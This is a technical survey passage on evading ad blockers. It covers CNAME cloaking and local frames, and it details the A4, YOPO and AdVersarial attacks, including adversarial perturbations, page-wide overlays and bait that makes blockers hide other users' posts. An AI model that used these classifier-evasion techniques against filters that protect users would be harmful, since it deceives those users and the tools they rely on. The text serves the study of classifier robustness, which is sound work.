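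A publisher can use a DNS alias, or CNAME record, to point a subdomain such as `metrics.news.example` to an ad network's server. The browser follows the alias, but the URL in the page still shows the publisher's name. Researchers call this CNAME cloaking when the alias hides a tracker. According to *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (2020), tracking companies ask their clients to delegate a subdomain for this purpose.

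Shin and colleagues forbid their attacker to use CNAME cloaking, reasoning that an ad network typically can't change a publisher's DNS and that few sites use the technique. The restriction is a little odd when the publisher is colluding, but it makes their attack harder, so it doesn't inflate their results. They cite a 2020 count that found CNAME cloaking on 0.58% of the 300,000 most popular sites, or about 1,740 sites. Vekaria and colleagues report it on one in ten of the top 10,000, or about 1,000 sites. The two figures would be consistent if the technique is concentrated on large sites.

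A blocker can't refuse every alias. *Towards Understanding First-Party Cookie Tracking in the Field* (2022) notes that companies also use aliases to put their own domain name on a content delivery network, which serves copies of files from machines near the visitor. For its measurements, the study looked up each host during the page visit and replaced it in the URL with the real destination. A blocker that did the same could apply its ordinary rules to the resulting URL.

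That defence fails if the real destination is uninformative. In server-side tracking, the browser sends data to a server that the publisher controls, which forwards it to the tracking company. *SST-Guard* studied Google Analytics set up this way and found that roughly 21% of the domains involved had aliases, which led to generic cloud infrastructure rather than to a known tracker. A publisher could relay ads in the same way, but ad networks have reason to dislike this, because a publisher that relays all the traffic could report fake visitors.

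### Adding elements and removing them

Adding content to the DOM is safer than removing it. Zhu and colleagues apply what they call a non-decreasing principle, under which a count such as the number of nodes may not fall below its original value. They reason that extra content shouldn't disturb what is already there, whereas removing something can have unpredictable effects.

Renaming an element can damage a page as much as removing it. Suppose the banner sits in a container with the id `banner-top`, and AdGraph detects the keyword. If the publisher renames the container `box-7`, style rules for `banner-top` stop applying and scripts that look up that id no longer find the container. One of those scripts may be the ad's own, which uses the id to place the picture. The publisher can update the id in its own files but not in those of other companies whose code runs on the page.

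YOPO avoids renaming by wrapping the script tag in new elements, which moves the container with the keyword further up the tree. This can help only if the blocker checks just the nearest ancestors. Wrapping also changes the type of the tag's parent, another AdGraph feature, without replacing the existing parent.

A4 and YOPO both hide the elements they add. A4 inserts paragraphs of random text with the `hidden` attribute. Shin and colleagues considered rows of identical paragraphs too easy to filter out, so YOPO copies `p`, `div` and `span` elements already on the page and hides the copies. These types of element don't run code or send requests, whereas a copied image would fetch its file again and a copied script might run twice.

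Even a hidden addition can break a page, because style rules and scripts may depend on an element's position. A rule that enlarges the first paragraph of each story has no visible effect if a hidden paragraph now comes first. A slideshow script that counts the children of its container will also count a hidden one and may show the visitor a blank slide.

The `hidden` attribute works like a default style, so a site's own style sheet can override it. If the site's rules set a display mode for a class called `card`, a hidden copy of a card that keeps its class will appear on the page. Zhu and colleagues suggest hiding new elements through the site's existing style sheets instead, mainly so that a simple scan of those elements finds nothing suspicious. A sufficiently specific rule there would also keep the site's other rules from displaying the copy.

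Hiding a wrapper is riskier than hiding a sibling because it can hide the ad too. On dezeen.com, YOPO placed Google's ad script inside a hidden `picture` element, and the ad still appeared at the top of the page, evidently because the script inserts its ads elsewhere. A script that inserts the banner beside its own tag would have put it inside the hidden wrapper.

An edit can also change how the blocker treats everything else on the page. Extra nodes raise the graph's totals for every later request, so some harmless ones may now look like ads. Shin and colleagues call this collateral damage and found it on 39 of the 100 pages they tested with AdGraph. If the blocker now blocks the site's login script, visitors can't sign in, even though the publisher's HTML is sound.

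An attacker could reduce some of these risks by putting all additions at the bottom of the page, far from anything that depends on position. This increases the total number of nodes but doesn't change the ad's siblings or its parent's connections. To change those features, the attacker has to edit the nodes around the ad.

### Code that does nothing useful

Some machine-learning blockers also examine the ad's code or record what it does. WebGraph, a successor to AdGraph, counts actions such as reading and writing cookies, and AdFlush analyses the text of the script. The ad network can influence both by appending code to its own script. One statement that reads the page's cookies and discards the result raises the cookie-read count. Declaring variables with very short names lowers the average name length, and adding blank lines lowers the average line length.

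Whether the added code has to run depends on the blocker. WebGraph counts what code does when it runs, so a cookie read behind an always-false condition would have no effect. AdFlush parses the file into a syntax tree and counts short sequences of code constructs, so code that never runs counts too. Code that never runs is safer, since an extra cookie write changes what the browser stores and might overwrite an existing cookie with the same name.

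The publisher can't append anything to a script that the browser fetches from the ad network. The publisher could host an edited copy, but the copy would miss the ad network's later updates.

### Requests that scripts create

Loading the banner takes two requests. The request for `show.js` is static because its URL is written in the HTML, while the request for the picture is dynamic because a script creates it at run time.

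A4 edits only static requests, which make up about 60% of the ad requests that AdGraph detects. YOPO likewise edits the HTML before the browser renders it and leaves out requests that scripts create later. An attack may therefore count as a success because it gets `show.js` past the blocker, even if the blocker then cancels the picture that the script requests. In that case, the visitor sees no ad and the publisher earns nothing, so a publisher can't treat the success rate as the share of ads that visitors see.

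Zhu and colleagues suggest three ways to reach dynamic requests:

- The publisher runs the page's scripts on its own server and sends the finished page, so that the ad requests are already in the HTML. They expect the remaining differences between visits to be small, because much of the content that varies sits inside frames that AdGraph doesn't analyse.
- A script in the page alters ad URLs as they arise and leaves the structure alone. Computing a full perturbation takes A4 nearly 15 minutes on average, which is far too slow while a visitor waits.
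- The ad network computes the perturbations itself, if it is willing to collude fully.

Running scripts on the server looks hard to combine with ads auctioned for each visitor, because the server would have to hold the auction before sending the page. The ad network knows the banner's image URL before anyone else and can rewrite it at the source, so full collusion is the most natural fit for the banner.

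### How sites get around blockers in practice

Sites have methods that take less effort, and most of them are circumvention rather than evasion. *Local Frames* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) measured one that uses iframes, which are pages inside a page. An iframe normally has its own URL, but a local frame has no URL of its own and starts as an empty document, usually labelled `about:blank`, which a script then fills. Under the HTML standard, it inherits its origin (the scheme, host and port) from the document that created it. Some blockers instead work out the origin from the frame's address, find only `about:blank`, and fail to apply the rules for that site.

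Ukani and colleagues crawled 21,965 sites and found local frames on 56% of them. These frames made 96,262 requests, of which 73.7% matched rules in popular filter lists, and 14.3% of all the sites had at least one matching request. They then tested six blocking tools on pages they had built and found 19 vulnerabilities, at least one in each tool.

The crawl figures show how often sites make unwanted requests from local frames, not how often those requests succeed. In the tests, only Brave's iOS app failed to stop requests that it should have blocked. Apple limits a content-blocking extension to 150,000 rules, so Brave had written a separate mechanism for the rest, which got the origin wrong. Most of the other failures involved cosmetic rules or protective code that the blocker injects into pages. With those tools, a local frame could reveal an ad that should have been hidden, but a request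 that matched a network rule would still be blocked.

Ukani and colleagues stress that the figures do not establish a motive either. An advertising trade body recommended such frames in 2008 for ads that expand or move around the page. Brave, Apple, AdGuard and DuckDuckGo have since released fixes. The maintainer of uBlock Origin Lite fixed code injection but not the cosmetic rules, expecting that fixing them would slow the browser.

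Ukani and colleagues also summarise earlier work on other ways to evade ad blockers. A 2020 analysis of 10,000 sites found 1,612 cases in which a blocked script had moved to a new domain. A Chrome bug once stopped extensions from intercepting WebSockets, a type of two-way connection, so sites could use them to reach ad companies. In 2016, 2% of sites used WebSockets, and 60% of those connected to advertising or analytics companies. Some sites write the ad directly into their HTML, which leaves no ad request to classify. Others put advertising code and necessary code in the same script, so blocking it breaks the page.

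A publisher can also detect the blocker and ask the visitor to disable it. *Agentic AI* describes detection scripts that plant a bait element styled like an ad and check whether it disappears, and reports them on roughly 6–7% of high-traffic sites. Other estimates range from 0.7% to 30.5%. These estimates probably differ partly because they count different things, since a site can detect a blocker without reacting visibly. *From Blocking to Breaking* (Roongta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) checked the front page and three inner pages of 1,500 sites for requests to disable the blocker. It found them on 15 sites (1.00%) with uBlock Origin and 25 (1.67%) with Adblock Plus.

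### When an adversarial example is worth its cost

Most publishers today don't need to evade a machine-learning blocker, because filter lists do most of the blocking and a new domain or a DNS alias defeats a list rule. Zhu and colleagues report that AdGraph can't handle ad resources inside iframes, so a publisher might evade it by using its own short script to create a local frame and write the ad into it. They didn't test this, and a deployed blocker could add support for such frames. Brave's PageGraph, which Ukani and colleagues used for their crawl, already records what happens inside local frames.

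The easier changes have drawbacks, mainly that the publisher must trust the ad network more. With a DNS alias, the browser treats the ad network's machine as part of the site and sends it any cookies that the site shares among its subdomains, possibly including login cookies. A local frame gives the ad access to the whole page. A script like the banner's already has that access because it runs in the page, but an ad that would otherwise sit in an isolated frame gains much more access. An adversarial example keeps the ad on its own domain and doesn't change its access.

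The case for adversarial examples therefore depends on blockers improving in other ways. If a widely used blocker followed aliases, handled frames correctly and classified every request, a publisher would have few easy options left besides relaying the ads itself or writing them into its HTML. To use adversarial examples, it would still have to repeat the search for them whenever the page changed enough to shift the features or the blocker's developers retrained the classifier. The search takes nearly 15 minutes per ad request, which is practical for an article that stays the same for months, but not for a front page that changes every few minutes.

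## Attacks on blockers that look at the page

Unlike AdGraph, perceptual ad blockers examine what the visitor would see, whether that is the label that marks an ad, the ad's image, or a screenshot of the whole page. Their designers hoped to avoid the contest over addresses and markup. A publisher can rename a file without any visitor noticing, but changing how an ad looks has a downside for the advertiser, and removing its label may be illegal. The US Federal Trade Commission and similar agencies elsewhere require ads to be clearly recognisable, and many ad networks mark theirs with the AdChoices logo, a small icon that often appears beside the word "AdChoices".

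In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) argued that this hope was mistaken. They attacked seven visual classifiers with changes that visitors shouldn't notice, and presented the paper at the CCS security conference in 2019. An attacker can change one pixel without affecting the others, but the altered pixels still have to reach the screen through working HTML, and on most pages no single party controls the whole screen.

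### Labels, images and screenshots

Ad-Highlighter, a browser extension from 2017 and the first perceptual ad blocker, looks for the labels that identify ads. It compares each image element in the DOM with 12 known versions of the AdChoices logo and blocks the frame around any match. It can also run text recognition on the images, but this is off by default because it is slow.

An ad network can defeat Ad-Highlighter without an adversarial example, because the extension assumes that an image in the DOM looks the same on screen. CNN's site loaded several logos as one image file and used style rules to show only the part it needed. Ad-Highlighter examined the whole file and recognised nothing. Facebook kept rearranging the HTML behind its "Sponsored" caption to evade blockers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a perceptual blocker has to work on the pixels the browser renders, or it will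 face the same arms race over markup as earlier blockers.

Din, Tigas and colleagues (2019) built PERCIVAL, a small neural network in Chromium and Brave that checks each image after the browser decodes it but before it appears. The network resizes the image to 224 by 224 pixels and labels it "ad" or "non-ad", which takes about 11 milliseconds, and the browser blanks the ads. On 6,930 images from news sites, its labels matched EasyList's 96.76% of the time. It did worse on Facebook, where over 35 days of ordinary browsing it missed 106 of 354 ads and blocked 68 of 1,830 other images, including some posts by companies about their own products.

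Sentinel went further and used a screenshot of the whole page. *Sentinel is Online* (Woolford, 2018) announced it for Adblock Plus and asked users to send screenshots of their Facebook feeds as training data. Sentinel used an object detector, a network that takes an image and returns rectangles around the things it has learned to find. Its design, YOLOv3, proposes 10,647 rectangles for every image, gives each a confidence score, and keeps those above 0.5. The blocker can then cover those areas or remove the elements beneath them.

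All these blockers act after the browser has fetched the ad, so they can hide it from the visitor, but they don't save bandwidth or stop the ad network from recording the visit.

### Altering the logo or the ad

Tramèr and colleagues collected about 860 small images, including 41 AdChoices logos, and 59 frames, 39 of which held ads, from ten popular news sites. The ad network alters the logo in their strategy C1 and the ad itself in C2. The table gives their results for the six classifiers that examine individual images or frames. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two of the 255 steps a screen can show. The L2 norm measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

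| Classifier | What it looks for | Missed without an attack | Limit on the change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing (Ad-Highlighter) | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | At most 3 transparent rows or columns added | 100% |
| SIFT | AdChoices logo with text | 0 of 17 | L2 norm of 1.5 | 100% |
| Text recognition (Ad-Highlighter) | AdChoices logo with text | 1 of 17 | L2 norm of 2.0 | 100% |
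| YOLOv3 | AdChoices logo inside a frame | 5 of 29 | 4/255 per pixel | 100% |
| ResNet | Ad in a frame | 21 of 39 | 2/255 per pixel | 100% |
| PERCIVAL's network | Large ad in a frame | 3 of 33 | 2/255 per pixel | 100% |

The samples are small, and some of the classifiers were weak to begin with. ResNet missed more than half the ads before the attack. Still, the attack succeeded in every test, across very different kinds of classifier.

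Average hashing shrinks an image to a small grid and records which cells are brighter than average. Slight changes in brightness rarely affect the result, so PGD-style noise is useless against it. Adding a few transparent rows to a logo shifts it within the grid and changes the record, but the logo looks the same when placed over an ad. SIFT finds distinctive points such as corners and counts how many resemble points in a template. It has no training loss for an attacker to use, so Tramèr and colleagues defined their own resemblance score and lowered it with a method that needs only the score's value, not its derivative. They attacked the text recogniser with known techniques, and in one demonstration got it to read Facebook's "Sponsored" caption as "8parisared".

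The attacks on ad images used ordinary gradient methods. To check that the attacks worked in a real browser, Tramèr and colleagues built a web page with two normal ads and one altered ad and opened it in PERCIVAL's version of Chromium. The browser blanked the normal ads and displayed the altered one.

C1 and C2 both need the ad network to take part, because a publisher can't alter a picture that arrives in a frame from someone else's server. Laying something over the frame doesn't help against PERCIVAL, which reads each image before the page's styling affects it. Because PERCIVAL reads images so early, it doesn't block pictures that a script draws pixel by pixel on a canvas element, as Din and colleagues note. It also skips images smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. An ad network could use either gap without computing a perturbation.

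### Altering a page that several parties fill

A blocker that classifies screenshots gives the publisher a way to attack it, because the publisher's own content is now part of the classifier's input. But the publisher doesn't know which ads will appear in the frames, and the ad network doesn't know which article will surround its ad. An attack computed for one exact screenshot could fail once the other party changed something. It would also be impractical for either party to compute a separate attack for every pairing of page and ad.

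Adblock Plus had not released Sentinel's network, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a substitute with the same YOLOv3 design. One author collected 2,901 screenshots of news pages, most of them made by replacing the ads on real pages with other ads. Different authors developed the attacks, and the two groups didn't discuss their work. On 20 test screenshots containing 30 ads, the substitute missed six ads and marked two areas that weren't ads.

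The attack combines two existing ideas, universal perturbations and physical attacks on cameras. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that works on many inputs, which the attacker finds by optimising over many examples at once. In a physical attack, a sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker optimises it over many simulated views. Similarly, the publisher's perturbation has to work as the rest of the page changes.

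Let $x$ be a screenshot and $x \odot \delta$ the same screenshot after the attacker has applied the perturbation $\delta$ to the area it controls. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ that gives the lowest total loss over a training set $D$:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in D} L(x \odot \delta), \qquad L(x \odot \delta) = \sum_{b=1}^{10{,}647} \max\big(\mathrm{conf}_b(x \odot \delta) - (\tau - \kappa),\ 0\big)$$

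Here $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the detector's confidence in rectangle $b$, $\tau$ is the threshold of 0.5, and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.1. A rectangle with confidence 0.9 then adds 0.5 to the loss, and one with confidence 0.3 adds nothing. When the loss reaches zero, every rectangle is at or below 0.4 and the detector reports no ads. (Unlike the loss in the PGD formula, this one measures how far the attacker still has to go, so the attack lowers it.)

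For strategy C3, the publisher's attack, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacker collects 200 screenshots of news sites, none of which appears among the 20 used for testing.
2. It starts with a small image, the tile, and repeats it across each screenshot at 99% transparency. A mask the size of the page would be a large file and would fit only one screen size.
3. It runs the detector on the results, adds up the losses, and adjusts the tile in the direction that lowers the total, over and over.
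4. The publisher places the finished tile, a file of 20 KB, in an element that covers the whole page. One style property (`z-index`) keeps this element on top, and another (`pointer-events`) lets clicks pass through to the links and buttons beneath.

At 99% transparency, the tile can change a pixel's colour values by at most about 2.5 out of 255. With the overlay in place, the detector missed all 30 ads in the 20 test screenshots, though it would have missed six of them anyway. The overlay kept working in Chrome when the visitor scrolled or resized the window. Any publisher could copy the same file onto its own site.

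Tramèr and colleagues made a second overlay that overloads the detector instead of suppressing its detections. The detector then draws far too large rectangles or misses the real ads, so the blocker must either do nothing or cover most of the page.

Before taking its screenshot, a blocker could use a simple rule to find and delete a near-transparent element that covers the page and ignores clicks. Tramèr and colleagues expected this and built a less conspicuous attack for BBC pages, which altered only a strip of white background, 40 by 1,020 pixels, directly below the ad frame. No pixel changed by more than 3/255, yet the detector missed the ad on all the test pages. A YOLOv3 network uses the entire screenshot to judge each rectangle, so pixels outside an ad can affect whether it finds the ad.

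The ad network has a harder task because it controls only the contents of its frames. Tramèr and colleagues found it hard to make one perturbation that would protect every ad on every site. They found that the pixels that most affected the detector's output were mostly around the ads rather than in them. The detector had apparently learned where news sites put advertising, and the publisher controls those surroundings.

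They therefore limited the ad network to one site. They took 180 screenshots from BBC Sport, applied the same perturbation to every ad frame, and minimised the loss as before, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The attack succeeded on 95% of 20 further pages according to their results table, and on 100% according to their text. A single page could account for the difference. An ad network that serves thousands of sites would need a perturbation for each site or type of layout, which is laborious but possible.

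### Making harmless content look like an ad

The publisher can also reverse the attack by planting bait that the classifier mistakes for an ad (strategy C4). Detection scripts already use similar bait, but this element looks innocuous to the visitor.

Bait is particularly useful against perceptual blockers because they don't cancel requests, so the publisher's server receives the usual traffic. The attacker makes bait by raising the detector's confidence instead of lowering it. Tramèr and colleagues produced a small page footer that triggered the screenshot detector on 19 of the 20 test pages. A version for the BBC, hidden in the page header, worked on every test page. For Ad-Highlighter's text recogniser and for ResNet, nearly opaque black rectangles worked best. In the PERCIVAL test, the browser also blanked plain boxes that Tramèr and colleagues had altered as bait.

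A detection script can detect only what the page's own code can observe. A blocker built into the browser can paint over the bait and leave the DOM unchanged, so the script finds nothing missing. An extension has less control. It can replace the functions that scripts use to inspect the page so that they report the original DOM, but the publisher's script can create an empty frame and get unmodified copies of those functions from it. The bait is therefore a much greater threat to extensions than to blockers built into the browser, such as PERCIVAL.

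False alarms can also harm other people. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues imagined a Facebook user, Jerry, who posts an altered picture next to a post by Tom. The picture makes the detector more confident that a rectangle around Tom's post contains an ad, and the blocker hides the post from everyone who uses it. Facebook's security rules would not let Jerry delete Tom's post, but the blocker can edit anything on the page, and Jerry can influence the classifier that determines what it hides.

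Din and colleagues deny that PERCIVAL has this flaw. They say that one of the supposedly harmless pictures used against it wasn't harmless and the other was a blank white image. They report that PERCIVAL correctly displayed the ordinary stock pictures they used instead. Their argument is sound as far as the design goes, because PERCIVAL classifies each image separately, so one image can't affect the result for another. The Jerry attack depends on a detector that processes the whole page at once.

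### Labels, retraining and who has the advantage

The main reason to expect perceptual blocking to last was that ads must be labeled. That requirement doesn't prevent these attacks, because people can still read the altered logo as "AdChoices" and recognize the altered ad as an ad. Tramèr and colleagues therefore say that their attacks break no existing rule on deceptive advertising. That seems right for rules about what consumers can see, though no regulator has had to consider a label designed so that people can read it but software can't. The logo was already an incomplete signal, appearing on about 60% of the ads on the 500 most popular sites in measurements that Tramèr and colleagues cite.

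A better objection is that PERCIVAL can be retrained. Din and colleagues point out that retraining takes nine minutes on one graphics processor and that the model, at 1.7 MB, is small enough to send to users often. To show what retraining could achieve, they trained a network of a different design on their existing data. It correctly classified every adversarial image Tramèr and colleagues had made for PERCIVAL.

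This shows that an attack can stop working when the model changes, but the test images were made against the old model, so the new one may be just as easy to attack. An ad network can download each update on the day users receive it and compute new perturbations. Din and colleagues accept that a determined attacker might also find images that fool several models at once, and claim only that frequent updates make evasion take more effort. How much more is unclear, since neither group tested more than one round of attack and defense.

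Tramèr and colleagues think the attacker would win a longer contest, mainly because of where the blocker runs. The classifier sits on the user's own machine, so anyone can inspect it, and hiding its code would only push the attacker towards methods that query it. The attacker can spend hours preparing a perturbation offline, while the blocker has to decide before the visitor gets impatient. Known defences train the classifier against a particular kind of change, such as one that alters each pixel by no more than a set amount, and tend to fail against other kinds. Even detecting that someone had tampered with an image wouldn't settle whether to block it, because the image might be a disguised ad or bait.

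This last argument is the most specific to ad blocking and is hard to answer. They make a weaker claim about combined blockers, that one using both filter lists and a visual classifier is open to attacks on either. This is true of bait, which needs to trigger only one of the two. But an ad has to get past both, so adding a visual classifier to a filter list can still catch ads whose owners have evaded only the list.

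### What became of perceptual blocking

Neither PERCIVAL nor Sentinel became a standard part of an ad blocker. A user of Brave's forum asked for PERCIVAL in *{Feature Request} Integrate percival adblock into brave*, but someone replied rejecting the idea because it "would break far too much". In *Project Moonshot*, a 2022 series of posts, eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, reported that it had tried detecting ads in screenshots and dropped the idea. Such a system was easy to dodge, the models were too heavy for a browser, and the same picture could be an ad in one place and ordinary content in another. eyeo switched to classifying the page's HTML, which it called much more robust.

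Large models that can interpret images have since revived the idea. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025) presented a prototype extension and experiments done at AdGuard, another maker of ad blockers. According to the Chrome Web Store's *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)* listing, users can write a rule that has a model check whether an image shows "product advertisement or sponsored content", and the extension blurs whatever matches. The listing, last updated in November 2025, showed 159 users. Ad-Shield's *Do Adblockers Use AI To Block Ads?* (2026) reports that sending screenshots to a model was the most accurate of AdGuard's methods but took 10 to 15 seconds. Ad-Shield works for publishers, so it has some interest in describing such blockers as impractical, but even a delay of a few seconds would rule out blocking ads as a page loads.

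Speed matters less for tools that look for rarer and more harmful things. *PP3D* (2025) describes a browser extension that takes a screenshot every five seconds and classifies it as benign or malicious, to catch pages that manipulate visitors. The extension runs entirely on the user's device, so an attacker could study its model just as Tramèr and colleagues studied PERCIVAL's. AdGuard's prototype can instead use a model on a company's servers, which an ad network could still query but whose parameters it would not be able to access directly. Nobody appears to have published an attack on either tool.

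## How A4 searches for a change the page can carry

A4, short for Actionable Ad Adversarial Attack, edits a publisher's page until AdGraph classifies an ad request on the page as a non-ad. It follows a gradient, as PGD does, but every few steps it builds a page from the feature values it has reached and measures that page's actual features. Zhu and colleagues published the final version in 2021. A preprint, *A4* (2020), describes an earlier version that changed fewer features and disguised ad URLs differently.

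### What the attacker knows and wants

The publisher runs A4 before putting a page online. A4 reads the page's HTML, targets one ad request in it, and returns the HTML with the perturbation added. The publisher has grey-box access, and each query to the blocker returns only "ad" or "non-ad". AdGraph's code is public, so a real publisher could learn more, but Zhu and colleagues assume less because other machine-learning blockers could keep their models secret.

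In the *A4* preprint, the attack was meant to be "transparent" to the ad network, meaning that the network would carry on as before. The goal in the final version is only to avoid requiring drastic changes to the network's operations, because the attack's method of disguising URLs needs the network's help.

Let $x$ be the original features of the ad request, $x'$ the altered ones, and $P$ the label that the blocker gives. Zhu and colleagues state the attacker's problem like this:

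$$\min_{x'} \ \mathrm{Dist}(x' - x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(x') \neq P(x), \quad x' \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{feature}}, \quad x' \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{application}}$$

$\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how large the change is. The set $\mathcal{H}_{\text{feature}}$ contains every list of numbers that obeys explicit rules, such as that no count is negative. The set $\mathcal{H}_{\text{application}}$ contains the lists that a real page can produce. The problem needs both conditions because a list with ten more nodes and no more edges can obey every explicit rule even though no real page can produce it.

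A4 solves this problem only approximately. It stops at the first altered page that fools the blocker, though another altered page may well need a smaller change. Fixed limits on each feature, rather than the minimisation, keep the changes from growing too large. Zhu and colleagues consider exact methods such as mixed-integer programming too slow, and these would also need a formula for $\mathcal{H}_{\text{application}}$, which nobody has.

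### The features A4 may change

A4 can change only the features that the publisher knows how to change by editing the page. Zhu and colleagues went through AdGraph's 65 features by hand and chose 19, of which 8 describe the URL and 11 the page's structure.

| What the features describe | Features | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| The ad's URL (8) | Length | Count |
| | Whether it contains ad keywords, special characters, semicolons or ad dimensions; whether its query contains ad dimensions, screen dimensions or the page's own domain | Yes/no |
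| The whole page (3) | Number of nodes, number of edges | Count |
| | Average connectivity | Fraction |
| The element that makes the request (2) | Number of siblings, number of connections | Count |
| Its parent (4) | Number of siblings; inbound, outbound and total connections | Count |
| Nearby attributes (2) | Whether ad keywords appear in the attributes of elements above the ad, or of its parent's siblings | Yes/no |

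None of the 19 features A4 changes is categorical, so it can't produce a request that is both an image and a script, one of the faults that made plain PGD useless here. A4 also never changes the host in the URL, so the features that record whether the request goes to another company's server stay the same.

Some of the chosen features depend on each other. For example, the parent's total connections are the sum of its inbound and outbound connections, but a gradient step changes all three numbers separately, so the new values may not add up.

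The *A4* preprint changed only seven features, chosen because they had a strong effect and were easy to change without breaking the ad. The first six describe the URL. Changing these alone evaded AdGraph too rarely, so the preprint added the total number of nodes in the page. That number has little to do with the ad, and a publisher can raise it by adding elements anywhere. Zhu and colleagues advise blocker designers to be wary of such page-wide features, which reveal little about a particular request and give an attacker room to make changes.

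### Rules for valid numbers

A4 works with features scaled to run from 0 to 1. After a series of gradient steps, some of them will lie outside that range and some yes/no features will have values in between. A4 moves each one to a permitted value:

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(\min(1, x_i),\, 0) & \text{if feature } i \text{ is numerical} \\ 0 & \text{if it is yes/no and } |x_i| \le |x_i - 1| \\ 1 & \text{if it is yes/no and } |x_i| > |x_i - 1| \end{cases}$$

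In words, a numerical feature goes to the nearest end of the range if it has left it, and a yes/no feature becomes whichever of 0 and 1 is closer. The formula doesn't round counts to whole numbers, so a scaled value could still mean 8.4 siblings. The step that edits the HTML has to settle that, since it can only insert whole elements. (The preprint's formula has $\min(0, x_i)$ for counts, which would turn every positive count into zero and is presumably a misprint.)

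### Rules for keeping the ad and the page working

For counts, the non-decreasing principle becomes a simple rule. If the gradient asks for fewer siblings, A4 restores the original number:

$$x_i \leftarrow \max(x_i^{\text{original}},\, x_i)$$

Zhu and colleagues apply the same rule to average connectivity, although it is not a count. The rule limits only the feature changes A4 searches for, and adding new elements can still lower average connectivity as a side effect.

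Any change to the URL has to keep its meaning, and the versions of *A4* differ most in how they do this. The preprint wrote characters of ad-related keywords in another encoding. For instance, a URL can spell the letter "b" as `%62`, so `banner` becomes `%62anner`. A server that decodes URLs correctly reads the same address, but AdGraph's keyword search treated the URL as plain text and missed the encoded word. A blocker could undo this by decoding every URL before searching for keywords, and the preprint recommends that blockers parse URLs more carefully.

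The final version instead replaces the keyword with an arbitrary substitute. The ad server can't recover `banner` by decoding the substitute, so the ad network has to run the reverse proxy.

These rules don't cover the two yes/no features about nearby attributes. The publisher can easily turn a "no" into a "yes" by adding a hidden element with an ad keyword in its name. But to turn a "yes" into a "no", it would have to rename or move existing elements, which can break style rules and scripts. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how A4 avoids that.

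### Limits on the size of the change

Since a single limit on every feature can make a yes/no feature impossible to flip, Zhu and colleagues leave the yes/no features out of their norm. For a perturbation $\eta$ (here the attacker's intended change, as in the PGD formulas), they use

$$\|\eta\|_{\text{custom}} = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{numerical}} |\eta_i|$$

An attacker can flip all nine yes/no features without increasing this measure. That seems reasonable for visitors, who don't see the ad's URL, but it means the measure doesn't fully reflect how noticeable the edits are to someone who reads the page's source.

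Numerical features need a second adjustment, because pages differ so much in size. The average and largest node additions in the *A4* preprint, which it gives both as numbers and as percentages of the range in its data, imply a range of about 95,000 nodes. A limit of 0.3 of that range would let A4 add more than 28,000 nodes to a page that started with 1,000. A4 therefore applies two limits and uses the smaller:

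$$0 \le \eta_i \le \min(\epsilon_g \, r_i,\ \epsilon_l \, x_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the feature's range across the whole dataset and $x_i$ is its value on this page. The final version sets the global limit $\epsilon_g$ to 0.3 and the per-page limit $\epsilon_l$ to 0.5, so the page with 1,000 nodes can gain at most 500. The preprint used 0.8 for the per-page limit. (The 2021 formula makes the per-page limit a share of the perturbation itself, which would hold every change to half its own size. The preprint's formula uses the feature's value, which must be what Zhu and colleagues meant.)

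Taken literally, the per-page limit prevents A4 from adding siblings to a script tag that is alone in its container, because the tag starts with none and half of zero is zero.

The limits also don't seem to have worked as described for URLs. In the preprint, successful perturbations lengthened the URL by 21,165 characters on average. With a per-page limit of 0.8, an addition that long would require an original URL of more than 26,000 characters. The largest addition was 32,937 characters, exactly 30% of the range in the data, which suggests that only the global limit was applied. Zhu and colleagues report that the number of added nodes did stay within the per-page limit.

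### A neural network that imitates the forest

A4 needs a gradient, which AdGraph's random forest does not have. Iqbal and colleagues had not released their trained forest, so Zhu and colleagues trained their own as the target, using a new crawl and the published settings. They then trained a neural network as its surrogate, with three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 128 units.

The surrogate was trained on the same 453,526 requests as the forest, but its labels were the forest's predictions instead of the filter lists' labels. If the forest wrongly lets a certain kind of ad through, the surrogate should learn to do the same, because the attacker hopes to exploit that mistake.

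The surrogate agreed with the forest on 90% of test requests (91% in the preprint). Only about a fifth of the requests in AdGraph's original crawl were ads or trackers, and if the new data were similar, even a network that labeled every request "non-ad" would agree with the forest roughly 80% of the time. The attack also depends on how the two models respond to altered requests, which may be unlike any in the test set.

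The final version therefore corrects the surrogate during the attack, a step the preprint lacks. When the surrogate and the forest label an ad request differently, A4 trains the surrogate on that request with the forest's label. It repeats this until the two agree, up to ten times. This takes the publisher little extra effort, since it can query the forest anyway, and it improves the gradient for the request under attack. Zhu and colleagues don't examine whether training repeatedly on single requests makes the surrogate less accurate on others.

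### The loop

Each round of the search has six steps:

1. A4 computes the gradient on the surrogate and takes 15 steps in the direction that makes the request look less like an ad.
2. It applies the rules and limits to the result.
3. It subtracts the original features to find out what has to change, and edits the original HTML accordingly.
4. It renders the edited page, so that AdGraph's graph forms again from the beginning.
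5. It extracts all 65 features from the new graph, including those it never meant to change.
6. It sends these features to the forest. If the forest answers "non-ad", A4 stops and returns the page. Otherwise it begins another round, up to a maximum of 20.

Zhu and colleagues built A4 on Foolbox, a software library of standard attacks, and used the HTML parser Beautiful Soup to edit the pages. They rendered pages in what the preprint calls a lightweight fashion, using Chromium's timeline structure.

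Steps 4 and 5 deal with the side effects. A4 has no formula for how fifty new elements will change the other features, so it adds them and measures the result. The forest then classifies the request using features measured from the changed page, so any request that gets past it does so with the side effects included.

The pseudocode differs between the preprint and the final version, and neither paper discusses the difference. In the preprint, every round computes its perturbation from the original features, with the round's number as an additional input. In the final version, each round starts from the features of the page that A4 built in the previous round. A4 therefore computes the surrogate's gradient at the features of a real page, so an error from one round doesn't carry over uncorrected into the next. Both versions edit the original HTML in every round, so abandoned edits don't accumulate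 in the page.

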